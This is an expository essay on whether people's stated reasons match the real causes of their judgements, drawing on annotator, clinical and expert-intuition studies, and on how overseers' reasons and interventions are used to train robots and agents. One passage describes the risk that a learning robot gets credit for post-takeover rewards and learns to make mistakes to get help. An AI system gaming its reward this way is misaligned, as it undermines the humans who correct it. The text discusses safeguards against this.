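Some judgments may have no cause in the text. In *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (April 2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for people who had rated the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with many chatbots, people scored replies from 1 to 100. In 136 of the closely matched pairs (19.9%), the same person's two scores differed by at least 15 points, and the average gap in those pairs was 34. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to an identical exchange in which a chatbot answered "Hello" with a greeting and an offer of help.

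The researchers examined 44 cases in which one person gave the same exchange scores that differed by at least 15 points. They classified 25 (57%) as non-attitudes, meaning the rater had no opinion to report, and 14 (32%) as preferences constructed on the spot. These percentages apply only to inconsistent ratings, not to preference data as a whole.

The classification is also partly circular. Ghafouri and colleagues counted a swing as a non-attitude when the content, such as a greeting, gave no one a plausible basis for a preference. They then cited the link between type of content and type of inconsistency as evidence that inattention was not the cause, but their definitions help create that link.

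In their other dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The paper lists 91 of 100 annotators there as inconsistent, but that count includes prompts that merely resemble each other. When the researchers examined seven such pairs, they judged that four differed in meaning and should get different ratings. The more careful figure uses only the three pairs that did mean the same, where 47 of 281 comparisons (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of the same request.

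The PluriHarms annotators had all passed attention checks, which is better evidence against carelessness, though people can pass a check and lose focus later. The less consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on average. Leaving out the least consistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether leaving them out would produce a better reward model.

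Nobody asked these annotators to explain their scores. The one who scored the greeting 10 and later 100 could have called it impersonal the first time and friendly the second, and each remark would have sounded sensible. But the greeting hadn't changed, so nothing in it can explain the difference. Annotators face much the same problem whenever two answers are about equally good. Those comparing research reports still had to choose a winner and write down the dominant reason, and some of their reasons probably resemble the shoppers' remarks about identical stockings. Letting annotators record "no clear difference" would keep some of these reasons out of the data, although annotators in a hurry might overuse the option.

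## Reasons professionals give for stepping in

Many times a day, doctors have to explain why they overruled a computer. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's other drugs and may warn of an interaction. The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert, and many systems ask for a reason if the doctor overrides it. These records run to millions of entries and closely resemble an overseer's log, since both show a person overruling a machine and explaining why.

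Hospitals also hope to learn from the reasons doctors give for overriding alerts, much as an engineer would. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) lists several purposes for collecting them. The reasons can help identify which alerts need improving, show the pharmacist that the doctor has seen the danger, and protect the doctor against later malpractice claims. As with interventions, a feature of the case counts as a cause of an override if the doctor would have heeded the alert without it.

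### Blank boxes and long menus

*Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2007) covers 291,890 overrides at six medical centres run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. About 72% were of alerts that the department classed as critical, which required the doctor to type a reason. Doctors gave no reason in 53% of these cases, probably because the software accepted a space or a press of the enter key. Two pharmacists judged whether each reason would help a colleague decide if the prescription was safe. Of the reasons doctors wrote for critical alerts, 43% met this standard, or 20% of all responses if blanks are counted as failures. Some of the others said only that the patient had been taking both drugs, which leaves open whether the combination had done any harm. The pharmacists did not see the patients' records, so they could not tell whether the reasons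 were true.

Requiring people to pick a reason from a list doesn't ensure that they give an informative one. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022) analysed 4.2 million overrides of medication alerts at two hospitals in Riyadh, where doctors had to choose from a list. The most common choice, at 43%, was "Physician Approved Override", which only repeats that the doctor overrode the alert. Another 38% of entries used the option for giving no reason, so about four in five didn't explain the override. Doctors could also type a comment, and 68% of the 13,461 comments were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

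Wright and colleagues collected a year's data from ten American sites, where doctors overrode 91% of 3.1 million interaction alerts and gave a coded reason for 2 million of those overrides. The sites' menus listed from 3 to 100 reasons each, with 177 different reasons in all. The researchers sorted these into 12 categories, three of which accounted for 78% of the answers: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. But one site that made a reason compulsory supplied two thirds of all the answers, so the 78% largely reflects how doctors used that site's menu. The most common category, monitoring and precautions, was available at only half the sites. Doctors at the others presumably also meant to monitor some of their patients but could not select that reason.

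About 85,000 answers (4%) could not have explained the override of an interaction alert. They included "Patient is NOT pregnant" and a statement that the patient did not have a listed allergy. Half of the 177 reasons were of this kind, mostly because hospitals had reused one list for every type of alert. The 4% understates how often doctors chose carelessly, because it misses cases where a doctor clicked the first item on a list without reading it and that item happened to make sense.

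### Checking the reason against the chart

Many of these reasons describe something that a patient's records can confirm. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) randomly selected eight overrides from each of 62 prescribers in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard hospitals. Reviewers judged 338 of the 496 overrides medically appropriate. A pharmacist then checked the recorded reasons for those 338 against the patients' charts. A physician independently reviewed 80 of them and agreed closely with the pharmacist.

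| Recorded reason | What counted as confirmation | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | The doctor ordered the relevant test within a set time, such as three weeks for a blood-clotting test | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | The doctor changed the dose or, if the alert recommended none, monitored the patient and made any necessary change | 21 of 35 (60%) |
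| Patient has already tolerated combination | Five half-lives of the newer drug had passed, roughly the time it takes to build up fully in the body | 63 of 78 (81%) |

(The paper's abstract says there was no evidence for the claims that patients had already taken both drugs, but its results section reports the 63 confirmations.)

These figures are probably worse than typical because the researchers deliberately chose the prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Experience did not help, as staff physicians had carried out the action they stated in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 147 of 195 (75%) for other prescribers. These counts are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

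The pharmacist also looked at 80 overrides for which the prescriber had chosen "Other" and written nothing. The notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them, and in 47 the patient had been prescribed both drugs before. "Patient has already tolerated combination" was one of the listed reasons and might well have been true of these patients, but the prescribers didn't choose it. A blank answer is therefore poor evidence that a prescriber had no good reason.

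In six intensive care units, doctors could override an alert by marking it "Inaccurate warning", which should identify alerts to fix or remove. *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from “Inaccurate Warning” Overrides* (2018) checked 93 of these overrides against the patients' charts. Reviewers agreed with the doctor in 61 of them (66%), including 40 of 48 allergy alerts. In one case, someone had recorded a severe reaction to seafood as an iodine allergy, which triggered an alert for a heart drug. But all 15 warnings about interacting drugs were accurate, so a hospital that removed warnings because of those overrides would have removed sound ones.

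The doctors who chose "Inaccurate warning" for those 15 may still have had a sensible reason. The reviewers counted an interaction as a genuine risk however rare the harm, and most of the 15 concerned a disturbance of heart rhythm. The researchers suggest that doctors may have given the danger less weight because staff watch intensive-care patients closely. If so, their real reason was something like "we would notice in time", but they recorded it as a fault in the software. The researchers could not confirm this because nobody interviewed the doctors.

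An override can be right even when the reason given for it is wrong. In Slight, Beeler and Seger (2016), *A cross-sectional observational study of high override rates of drug allergy alerts*, independent reviewers approved of more than 96% of the overrides. That is little evidence that the explanations were accurate. Similarly, an overseer may be right to stop a robot but wrong about what made her do it.

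### Why a false entry is hard to interpret

Doctors clearly typed some of the bad entries, such as "Gjgfh", in haste. Convenience probably explains many more. Wright and colleagues suspect that doctors facing a long menu often choose the top item, or any item, to get on with the order. But doctors seem to have chosen "Inaccurate warning" deliberately, since even the doctor who used it most often chose it for only 39% of their overrides.

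It is plausible, but untested, that doctors choose "Will monitor" as their reason for overriding an alert to protect themselves. Monitoring is what a careful doctor ought to be doing, and this answer will look better than "I see forty of these a day" if the patient comes to harm. The second answer may often be nearer the truth, since doctors who see many irrelevant alerts tend to stop reading them, which researchers call alert fatigue. But a hospital is unlikely to include that answer in its menu of reasons.

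Some entries that look false may have been true when the doctor made them. A doctor can intend to order a blood test and then forget, and at nearly all of Wright's sites, doctors could not order the test from the alert window. The same applies to other reasons that are promises. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, which concerns a warning about high blood pressure in kidney patients, the most common reasons for overriding were that the doctor would repeat the measurement, review the chart or discuss it with the patient. If she then fails to do so, that does not show she was wrong about why she overrode the alert.

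A doctor confabulates only if she believes a reason she has no grounds for, and these records don't show what doctors believed. The best candidates for confabulation are the doctors' claims that 15 patients in Slight's sample had already tolerated the combination, which the charts didn't support. Even these doctors may have confused one patient with another or relied on something the patient had told them. The records therefore show that professionals often record empty or untrue reasons, but not that they deceive themselves.

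Even a reason that the chart confirms may not have caused the override. Suppose a doctor overrides every alert about patients who have taken the two drugs together before, and 90% of the alerts about patients who have not. If the alerts are otherwise alike, she would have overridden nine in ten of the first group's alerts without that history. The history therefore changed her decision in only one override in ten, although it would justify all of them and the chart would confirm it every time. If she considered the history each time, it may still be fair for her to cite it, but the chart can't show whether she did. Nobody has published override rates split this way, but with overall rates of 91% and 95%, many overrides would probably have happened regardless of the patient's details.

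The wording of the box encourages this. Doctors have to enter a reason before the order can go through, so they write a justification, as Swati did in the stocking shop.

### What doctors say they weigh

Policy capturing can get closer to the causes, because the researcher decides what varies between cases. *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies* (Evans, Harries and colleagues, 1995) used it with 35 family doctors in and around Plymouth, England. Each doctor read 130 imaginary cases of patients with raised cholesterol and marked how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug, from 0 to 100%. Each case listed 13 cues, such as cholesterol level, smoking, diabetes and the patient's attitude to treatment. The researchers generated the cues almost independently of one another, which makes their effects easier to separate than in the warehouse example, where fast robots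 always have leaning stacks.

For each doctor, they used regression to fit a weight to each cue, where 1 meant the doctor relied on that cue alone and 0 meant it made no difference. They called these weights the doctor's tacit policy. The stated policy came from an interview in which doctors rated, from 0 to 10, how much each cue had influenced the decisions they had just made. The table lists six cues that most doctors said had made them more likely to prescribe.

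| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors for whom it measurably did (of 33) | Median stated weight (0 to 10) | Average fitted weight (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cholesterol level | 34 | 31 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7 | 0.15 |
| Patient's attitude to treatment | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7 | 0.06 |
| Signs of diseased arteries | 28 | 6 | 6 | 0.09 |
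| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6 | 0.06 |

The doctors were right about the influence of cholesterol, which affected their decisions most, but much less accurate about the other medical risk factors. They rated family history as highly as diabetes, although diabetes had more than twice the effect.

Of the 13 cues, the doctors claimed to have used about ten each, but only about four each had a measurable effect. Even if those four were always among the ten, 57% of the claimed cues would have had no measurable effect, compared with 67% for cues picked at random. This comparison is too harsh on the doctors because it ignores the size of their ratings of the cues, which were highest for the cue that mattered most, and treats weak influences as absent. With 130 cases, if the cues together explained about half the variation in a doctor's ratings of the cases, a cue would need a weight of about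 0.13 to be statistically significant. Some doctors may have given family history a small weight that the study missed, but that would not justify a rating of 7 when cholesterol got 9.

The doctors' errors were mostly claims to have used cues that had not affected their decisions. When they said a cue had made no difference, they were usually right. The stocking shoppers made the opposite mistake and denied a real influence, but both mistakes fit Nisbett and Wilson's idea that people name plausible causes. Family history, for example, is an excellent reason for treating a patient, as every doctor has learned. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew the risk factors mattered but found it too hard to weigh so many in their heads.

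In her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995), Clare Harries, one of the researchers, again found that doctors used about four cues on average, whether they were judging a patient's risk of heart disease or deciding what to prescribe. The doctors also agreed with one another more in the policies they stated than in the policies fitted to their decisions, as one would expect if their statements came partly from shared training.

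She tested some more forgiving explanations of the mismatch, including that doctors know how they decide but can't express it as numbers from 0 to 10. If so, they should recognise an accurate description of their own decisions. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which seems to draw on the same research, asked 32 doctors to pick out their own policy from a set that included their colleagues'. They did no better with their stated policies than with the fitted ones. Doctors who knew their true weights but couldn't state them should have found the fitted policy easier to recognise than their own inaccurate account. In the thesis, she also rejected the possibility that the statistical model had produced the mismatch.

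In the 2000 paper's second study, 30 doctors had to choose which pieces of information to see before each judgement, so the researchers could record what they looked at. The weights the doctors stated resembled the pattern of what they looked at, but not the pattern of what affected their decisions. The researchers suggest that doctors know how much attention they give each piece of information. A doctor who says that family history influenced her may be accurately reporting that she checked it every time.

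This matches Ericsson and Simon's view that people can report what they were attending to. So an overseer who says "It was going too fast" may mean that she was watching the robot's speed. The speed could have been well within its usual range each time she looked, and something else could have made her press the button.

The doctors were much worse at identifying their reasons than people choosing between homes and films, who often knew theirs. The doctors had more cues to weigh, and they were describing their professional competence rather than their personal taste. Nineteen still gave an unflattering reason, saying they were less likely to treat smokers, and several defended this by asking why they should help people unwilling to help themselves. Only 11 doctors measurably treated smokers less readily, so the doctors claimed even this reason more often than they acted on it. The study is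 limited as evidence about practice because the patients were imaginary and only about a quarter of the doctors invited took part.

### Experts who act before they can explain

An overseer often has less time to think than a doctor reading a case on a screen. The psychologist Gary Klein, who studies how experts decide under pressure, describes a closer case in *Sources of Power* (1998). A fire lieutenant led his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. They sprayed it with water, but the water had little effect. They fell back to the living room, where the lieutenant began to feel that something was wrong and ordered everyone out. Soon afterwards, the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The main fire was in a basement he had not known about. He could not say what had alarmed him and attributed the feeling to extrasensory perception.

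Klein interviewed the lieutenant and arrived at a better explanation. The living room was hotter than a small kitchen fire should have made it, and the fire was too quiet because the floor was muffling the noise. This did not match the lieutenant's firm idea of how kitchen fires behave. On this account, he responded to real cues without knowing it, and the cause he first gave could not have been the real one.

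Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter reported a similar case in 1993. Experienced nurses in neonatal intensive care could tell that a premature baby was developing a serious infection before blood tests confirmed it, and often credited intuition. Long interviews about particular babies produced a list of specific cues, some of which were missing from the textbooks of the time.

The method, called the critical decision method, is much more careful than asking "Why did you do that?" *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes its use in a later study of how 19 neonatal nurses recognized a dangerous bowel disease. In an interview of up to two hours, each nurse picked a baby she had correctly suspected of having the disease, drew up a timeline of the case with the interviewer, and went through what she had noticed, suspected and done at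 each point. Militello derived a rule of thumb from these accounts. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly, make an experienced nurse watchful, and if signs of infection also appear, she usually calls a doctor.

Most of these questions ask what the nurse saw, which by Ericsson and Simon's standard is better than asking what influenced her. An interviewee could still construct a cue in good faith. By the time of the interview, the nurse knows that the baby had the disease, and she knows its signs. The lieutenant knows there was a large fire in the basement, and anyone who knows that can work out that the room above must have been hot and the noise muffled, even if they were never in the house. If an outsider would give the same explanation, the lieutenant's agreement with it is weak evidence that he remembers being alarmed by the heat. The interviewer also keeps probing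 until both of them are satisfied that they have covered the incident fully. This discourages the expert from saying "I don't know", and by the end he may be unable to separate what he remembers from what the two of them have worked out.

The choice of incidents adds to the problem, because stories of good intuition come from alarms that turned out to be justified. Lieutenants who pulled their crews out of houses where nothing then happened have less to tell, so we don't know how often lieutenants leave because a living room is hot and quiet.

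Militello partly guarded against this by also asking for hunches that had proved wrong and cases that nurses had missed. Wrong hunches are especially useful for finding causes, because a nurse explaining one can't work out the signs from the diagnosis. But Militello's tables seem to combine these cases with the correct hunches. Two coders largely agreed on which cues the nurses had mentioned, so the transcripts were clear, but the nurses may not have noticed those cues at the time. The paper also doesn't compare the nurses' accounts with the babies' charts.

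A chart might confirm that a baby's belly had swollen by noon but, as with the drug alerts, it couldn't show that the nurse wouldn't have acted without that sign. Klein's explanation is much more likely than extrasensory perception, and the cues may well be the right ones. Interviews are a good way to find possible causes, but confirming one requires a scenario in which only that cue changes.

### People who supervise machines

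None of these professionals was supervising a robot or an automated vehicle. It is unclear whether anyone has tested people who do this in a simulator, by changing one feature of a scene between otherwise identical runs and comparing the reasons they gave for taking over with the feature that made them do it.

Teegavarapu and colleagues linked takeovers of a simulated robot to stalled progress rather than to its latest action, but they did not ask their eight supervisors for reasons. Someone who has just taken over would probably point to the robot's last movement, because it is recent and makes a natural explanation. If the supervisors had done so, they would have named something that, under the fitted model, did not prompt most of the takeovers.

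## Training an agent on stated reasons

Many robots learn from human takeovers without anyone asking why the person took over. Their designers still have to assume a reason, because the reason determines what the robot should change.

### Learning from the correction alone

In *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018), a person watched a partly trained driving program weave between stationary cars on a two-lane road. Whenever the car seemed to be in an unsafe position, the person took the wheel, steered back to safety and returned control. The program learned to copy only those recoveries. Programs trained this way were quicker to learn to avoid collisions and stay on the road than programs trained by plain imitation or by an older method that switched control between person and program at random.

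In this method, the car's state triggers the takeover. Kelly and colleagues give the person a set *P* of permitted states and write

*g*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is not in *P*, and 0 otherwise

where 1 means that the person takes control. The person responds to the full state *x*, but the program gets only an observation of it. In the driving test this was seven numbers, including the car's speed and its distance from the next obstacle in each lane, while the person could see the road. The equations therefore allow for hidden cues, but the training has no step for dealing with them. It pairs the seven numbers with the person's steering, whatever the person was reacting to.

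Other methods attribute the intervention to the robot's last action. *ReIL* (Parnichkun, Dailey and Yamashita, 2022) assumes that the supervisor finds some actions acceptable in each situation and steps in when the robot chooses any other. The robot then receives a penalty, which must be below *r*/(1 − *γ*), where *r* is the worst reward possible in one step and *γ* is the factor by which the robot discounts each later step. The fraction is what the robot would get by earning the worst reward forever, so any action that leads to a takeover counts as worse than any that doesn't. If the worst reward is −1 and *γ* is 0.95, the penalty must be below −20.

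Teegavarapu and colleagues' recordings of takeovers suggest that penalizing the action just before a takeover will often punish the wrong one, since people seemed to react to several steps of poor progress. If a robot hesitates in front of a shelf for ten seconds and the overseer takes over just as it begins to move the right way, the penalty falls on the correct move.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' learning method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a suggestion about what to try. It adds a reward bonus for whatever the person does while in control, so the robot explores similar actions. The researchers chose a bonus over strict copying because people's corrections were worse than their planned demonstrations, and fully trained robots often chose other actions. The bonus matters less as takeovers become rarer. Q-OIL's success rates were 10% to 50% higher than those of rival methods, and on real robots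 it needed almost 30% less human effort.

If the good results that follow a takeover raise the value of the mistake that provoked it, the robot learns to make mistakes to get help. Both groups had to guard against this. Parnichkun and colleagues do not count any reward after the takeover begins. Q-OIL keeps a second estimate of value that leaves out the bonus, and uses it to judge the steps before the takeover.

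Newer methods change who steps in, or how. *BlenDAgger* (2026) mixes the person's corrections with the robot's actions instead of switching control between them. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) trains a model of people's decisions to intervene, because simple triggers, such as the robot's uncertainty, may not match them. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives most of the overseer's job to a program that compares the likely results of helping the robot and leaving it alone. Across five tasks, the human intervention rate averaged 0.77%, compared with 54% for a method that relied on a person, and the robot succeeded slightly more often.

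A false reason can't mislead any of these methods, because they don't use reasons. But a stop without a reason is ambiguous, and in the warehouse it fits 31 combinations of features. The learner will settle on whichever recorded features best predict the stops, or on the ones that are easiest to learn. A stated reason is meant to tell the learner which features matter, and engineers have found several ways to use one.

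### Marking what matters and blurring the rest

The most direct way to get a person's reasons is to ask them to point to what mattered. In an experiment in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2020), a trainer watches a program play a video game, marks its actions as good or bad, and draws boxes on the screen around whatever matters to that judgement. In the paper's motivating example, a car should brake, and the trainer would box the stop sign.

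The software makes five copies of the picture, with everything outside the boxes blurred to different degrees. The program learns from the trainer's judgement on both the original and the blurred copies. It also receives a penalty whenever blurring changes its estimate of how good an action is:

penalty = average of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*f*ᵢ(*s*), *a*)|

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the estimated value of action *a* in picture *s*, *f*ᵢ(*s*) is the *i*-th blurred copy, and the average runs over all copies and actions. The program therefore learns to ignore whatever the trainer left out.

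In a simple taxi game and in Pong, an agent trained on good and bad marks plus boxes around the relevant parts of the screen needed 35% less practice to reach near-perfect play than methods that used the marks alone. In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, adding the boxes did not help. In these tests, a hand-written program supplied the boxes and an already trained player supplied the marks. Three graduate students then supplied both for a car-racing game, in which the software highlighted every car and lane and the students deselected the irrelevant ones. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements in half an hour with boxes and 2,405 without, but the agent still learned much faster with the boxes.

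A wrong box can teach the robot to ignore the real cause of a correction. Suppose an overseer stops the robot because its stack is leaning, but boxes the colleague kneeling on the floor. The software blurs the stack, and the robot gets a penalty for distinguishing a leaning stack from a steady one. Rewards from ordinary practice, where nothing is blurred, may partly undo this learning.

Leaving a cause out has the same effect. If the colleague and the stack were both necessary causes and the overseer boxes only the colleague, her mismatch rate is zero, but the software still blurs the stack. If she boxes the stack and also a harmless patch of wet floor, the floor stays sharp, and the robot has to learn for itself that the floor doesn't matter. Low recall is therefore usually worse than low precision for this method.

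Guan and colleagues did not test wrong boxes, but two of their comparisons are similar. When they blurred or cropped pictures without regard to the boxes, the program learned no faster than with unaltered pictures, and in some games more slowly. They also tried a second network that predicted where a person would draw boxes in new pictures and masked everything outside them. This helped in Pong but hurt performance in the visually more complex games, perhaps because the network's predictions failed on unfamiliar pictures. Nobody measured how many of the predicted boxes were wrong, so neither result shows how many errors the method can tolerate.

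The timing of a box can be wrong too. The software applied each box to every frame shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before the trainer pressed the key, on the assumption that the same objects mattered throughout. If people react to a longer stretch of poor progress, as supervisors of the simulated robot seemed to, the moments that mattered may lie outside that window.

### Predicting the explanation

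An agent can also learn from a reason by trying to predict it. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) rewarded simulated agents for picking the odd one out of four objects in a room. For example, one object might be the only green one, while shapes and textures came in pairs. Before each choice, the agent received descriptions of the objects it faced, and afterwards it received a sentence naming the feature that made the choice right or wrong.

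The agent has a single memory that feeds several outputs, including one that chooses actions and one that produces an explanation. When the explanation differs from the target, training also adjusts the memory, which comes to represent the features that explanations mention. The agent needs no explanations once training ends. Giving it explanations as input, without training it to predict them, did not help.

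Agents trained with explanations chose the correct object 91.3% of the time in a two-dimensional room and 92.7% in a three-dimensional one. Agents trained without them did so 61.9% and 29.5% of the time, and picking at random among the four objects would give 25%. A program that knew the right answer generated every explanation, so the gains show the effect of accurate reasons. The researchers suggest that people could supply the explanations instead but did not test this. They also mention two earlier studies that found no benefit from explanations, one that used them as training targets for language tasks and one in a simple simulated environment.

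Another of their experiments closely matches the warehouse example, in which fast robots always have leaning stacks. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could use any of the three to earn the reward. The explanations mentioned only one of these properties. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture.

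| Feature | Agents that chose by it with no explanations | Agents that chose by it when explanations mentioned only that feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% | 95.5% |
| Shape | 24.2% | 87.5% |
| Texture | 15.4% | 86.2% |

(The figures are the average share of test choices, from three training runs in each condition.)

These explanations were all true, because all three features did make the object odd. But a trainer could reward agents for colour while sincerely believing that she was rewarding shape. Her agents would receive the same rewards and explanations as the shape group, so they would choose by shape about 87.5% of the time. Because the two features always went together in training, her mistake would appear only later, when the agents had to choose between a green triangle and a purple square.

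Lampinen and colleagues also trained agents on useless explanations, picked at random from all the sentences that could occur in any room. These agents did about as well as agents with no explanations. Other agents received random sentences that were true of the room but unrelated to what they had done. They learned the basic task slowly and failed altogether at a harder one, in which they had to change objects with a magic wand to discover which feature mattered.

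Random explanations therefore deprived the agents of the benefit of good ones but did little further harm, while consistent ones strongly influenced them. Experiments with deliberately wrong explanations seem to be rare, and this one included no agents trained on explanations that were mostly right but sometimes wrong in a predictable direction. This is a large gap, because one would expect human overseers to give explanations of that kind.

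### Turning the reason into text to learn from

Language models can learn directly from the wording of a reason. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists natural language as a type of feedback alongside corrections and comparisons. In one common arrangement, a person criticizes an answer, the model rewrites it to address the criticism, and developers train the model on the rewritten version. In another, developers turn criticisms into general rules. A language model grades new answers against the rules, and developers use the grades to train a reward model or the answering model itself.

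The study in which sixteen annotators wrote down their main reason for preferring one research report over another is of the second kind, because it aimed to learn marking criteria from people's preferences. The robot method from MIT and New York University, which turns a user's sentence into changes in the robot's list of features, is broadly similar.

A mistake spreads further through a rule than through a box or a predicted sentence. If an overseer wrongly says that the robot was too near a colleague, a method that learns from each stop separately has one bad example among many. But if an engineer turns her answer into the rule "keep five metres from people", the mistake affects every trip by every robot in the warehouse. However, anyone can read a rule before it is used and point out problems, such as aisles that are only three metres wide.

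Developers of driving systems now also train on written reasons. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a model that produces a short explanation along with its planned path. On difficult cases, its planning was up to 12% more accurate than that of a model trained on paths alone. People and software together produced the explanations used for training. The comparison shows that training with reasons can help, but not whether those reasons were the drivers' own.

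### Who explained the driving

The best-known collection of driving explanations was written by people watching videos of the driving, not by the drivers. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced this dataset, Berkeley DeepDrive eXplanation (BDD-X), which covers 6,984 dashcam videos and over 77 hours of driving. The explanations came from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who knew American traffic rules. Each worker watched a video, imagined being a driving instructor, and wrote what the driver did and why, for example that the car was changing lanes because a school bus ahead was pulling up.

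Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations are often rationalizations, because an observer generated them, and that collecting explanations from drivers has its own difficulties. Researchers have since used the dataset widely, and *X-Blocks* (2026) treats its explanations as a realistic stand-in for driving commentary.

These workers are in much the same position as the observers in the job-applicant study. They have shared ideas about why people brake, and in clear cases they are probably right. When a driver stops at a red light, the light is almost certainly the reason. But if she slowed down because a child was shouting in the back seat, the dashcam shows only the road, and a worker who has to explain the slowdown will presumably attribute it to something on the road.

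An observer who watches the whole video can also use information the driver didn't have. Suppose a driver brakes at ten seconds and a pedestrian steps out at twelve. The observer may write that the car slowed for the pedestrian. *Alpamayo-R1* identifies this problem in earlier datasets, along with reasons that merely describe the surroundings, and allows only factors that were visible beforehand in its own labels. This rule excludes events that happened too late to be causes, but it can't exclude earlier events that the driver never noticed.

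Other recent collections get their reasons from different sources, but they too describe the scene better than the driver's thinking. *CASCADE* (2026) contains 2,066 annotations by human experts, who trace chains of causes, such as a car stopping because a van has stopped at a stop sign. The video shows that the van stopped, but not whether the driver was responding to it. Each explanation in *nuReasoning* (2026) is a single sentence naming the main constraint on the car. According to the documentation, these explanations follow what the car did next and do not represent "the driver's internal reasoning".

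*Textual Explanations for Automated Commentary Driving* (2023) describes a smaller dataset from London that comes closest to recording drivers' own reasons. Drivers talked through what they were doing during 9.5 hours of recorded journeys, which by Ericsson and Simon's standard should be more reliable than explaining later. But annotators combined the commentary with their own judgement when they wrote the final labels. The labels use a vocabulary of only 34 words, compared with 1,668 in BDD-X explanations, so an unusual reason, such as an odd smell from the engine, would probably be missing from them.

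A car trained on any of these collections learns which explanations observers think fit a manoeuvre. This does no harm when the observer and the driver agree, but when they don't, the car learns to connect the driver's braking with something that didn't cause it.

### A hundred stops

The overall mismatch rate is a poor guide to how badly inaccurate reasons will mislead an agent. Suppose an overseer stops a warehouse robot 100 times, 70 times because of its speed and 30 times because it is near a person. She gives "too near" as the reason for all 30 of the nearness stops, but also for 28 of the speed stops.

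| What caused the stop | She said "too fast" | She said "too near" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 42 | 28 | 70 |
| Nearness to a person | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

Of the overseer's 100 stated reasons, 28 are wrong. Every "too fast" answer is right, so all the errors are among her 58 "too near" answers, 48% of which are wrong. An engineer who counts her answers will attribute 58% of the stops to nearness and conclude that the robot's main fault is getting too close to people. Nearness caused only 30% of the stops, and the robot's main fault is driving too fast, which caused the other 70%.

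Collecting more answers doesn't help, because her errors lean one way. The share of stops she attributes to nearness is

0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 0.58

since she says "too near" whenever nearness was the cause and 40% of the time when speed was. With 100 stops, chance could easily move the observed share by 5 percentage points in either direction. With 10,000 stops it would typically move it by half a point. The larger sample makes the engineer more confident in a figure that is 28 points too high.

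Errors in this direction are plausible if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people name respectable causes, because protecting a colleague is a more respectable reason for halting work than slight unease about speed.

The wrong answers also distort the distance that counts as "too near". Suppose the nearest person was one metre away on average when nearness caused the stop, and five metres away in the 28 stops that she misattributed. The average over all 58 stops is then about 2.9 metres. A robot that treats 2.9 metres as the distance at which people become uncomfortable will stay nearly three times as far away as it needs to, and may be unable to use a narrow aisle.

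The errors persist after training. Suppose the robot learns to keep its distance so well that nearness never causes another stop, but its speed doesn't change. Speed now causes every stop, yet the overseer still says "too near" for 40% of them. The engineer will think the robot needs more training around people, and each round will make it more timid without correcting its speed.

Random errors do less damage. Suppose instead that each stop has a 28% chance of getting the wrong one of the two reasons, whatever its cause. Nearness would then get

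0.30 × 0.72 + 0.70 × 0.28 = 0.41

of the credit. This is still too high, and more data wouldn't bring it down to 30%. But speed keeps the larger share, so the engineer correctly identifies the main problem, much as randomly flipped preference labels shrink a reward model's margins more than they change its rankings.

The distortion is smaller still if wrong answers are spread over many reasons. If there were ten possible reasons and the 28% of answers that are wrong were spread evenly over the nine incorrect ones, speed would get about 51% of the credit and nearness about 24%. The eight reasons that caused no corrections would get about 3% each. The ratio of speed to nearness would be 2.2 to 1, close to the true 2.3 to 1.

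An engineer who knew how often the overseer says "too near" when speed was the cause could correct for her errors. That rate is 40% here, so subtracting 40% from the observed 58% and dividing by 60% gives 30%, the true share for nearness. But the rate can't be worked out from her answers alone. Knowing only that 28% of her reasons are wrong isn't enough, because the same 28% could come from the random errors.

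The effect of the 28 bad answers depends on how they are used in training. If she marks boxes on the camera picture, the robot blurs whatever showed its speed in those 28 scenes, such as a rapidly approaching shelf. If the robot learns to predict her answers, it comes to represent distance better than speed, and the bias will be strongest where speed and nearness usually occur together. If an engineer writes rules from the most common reasons, the rule about distance comes first, and the one about speed may never be written.

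### When the robot can't perceive the cause

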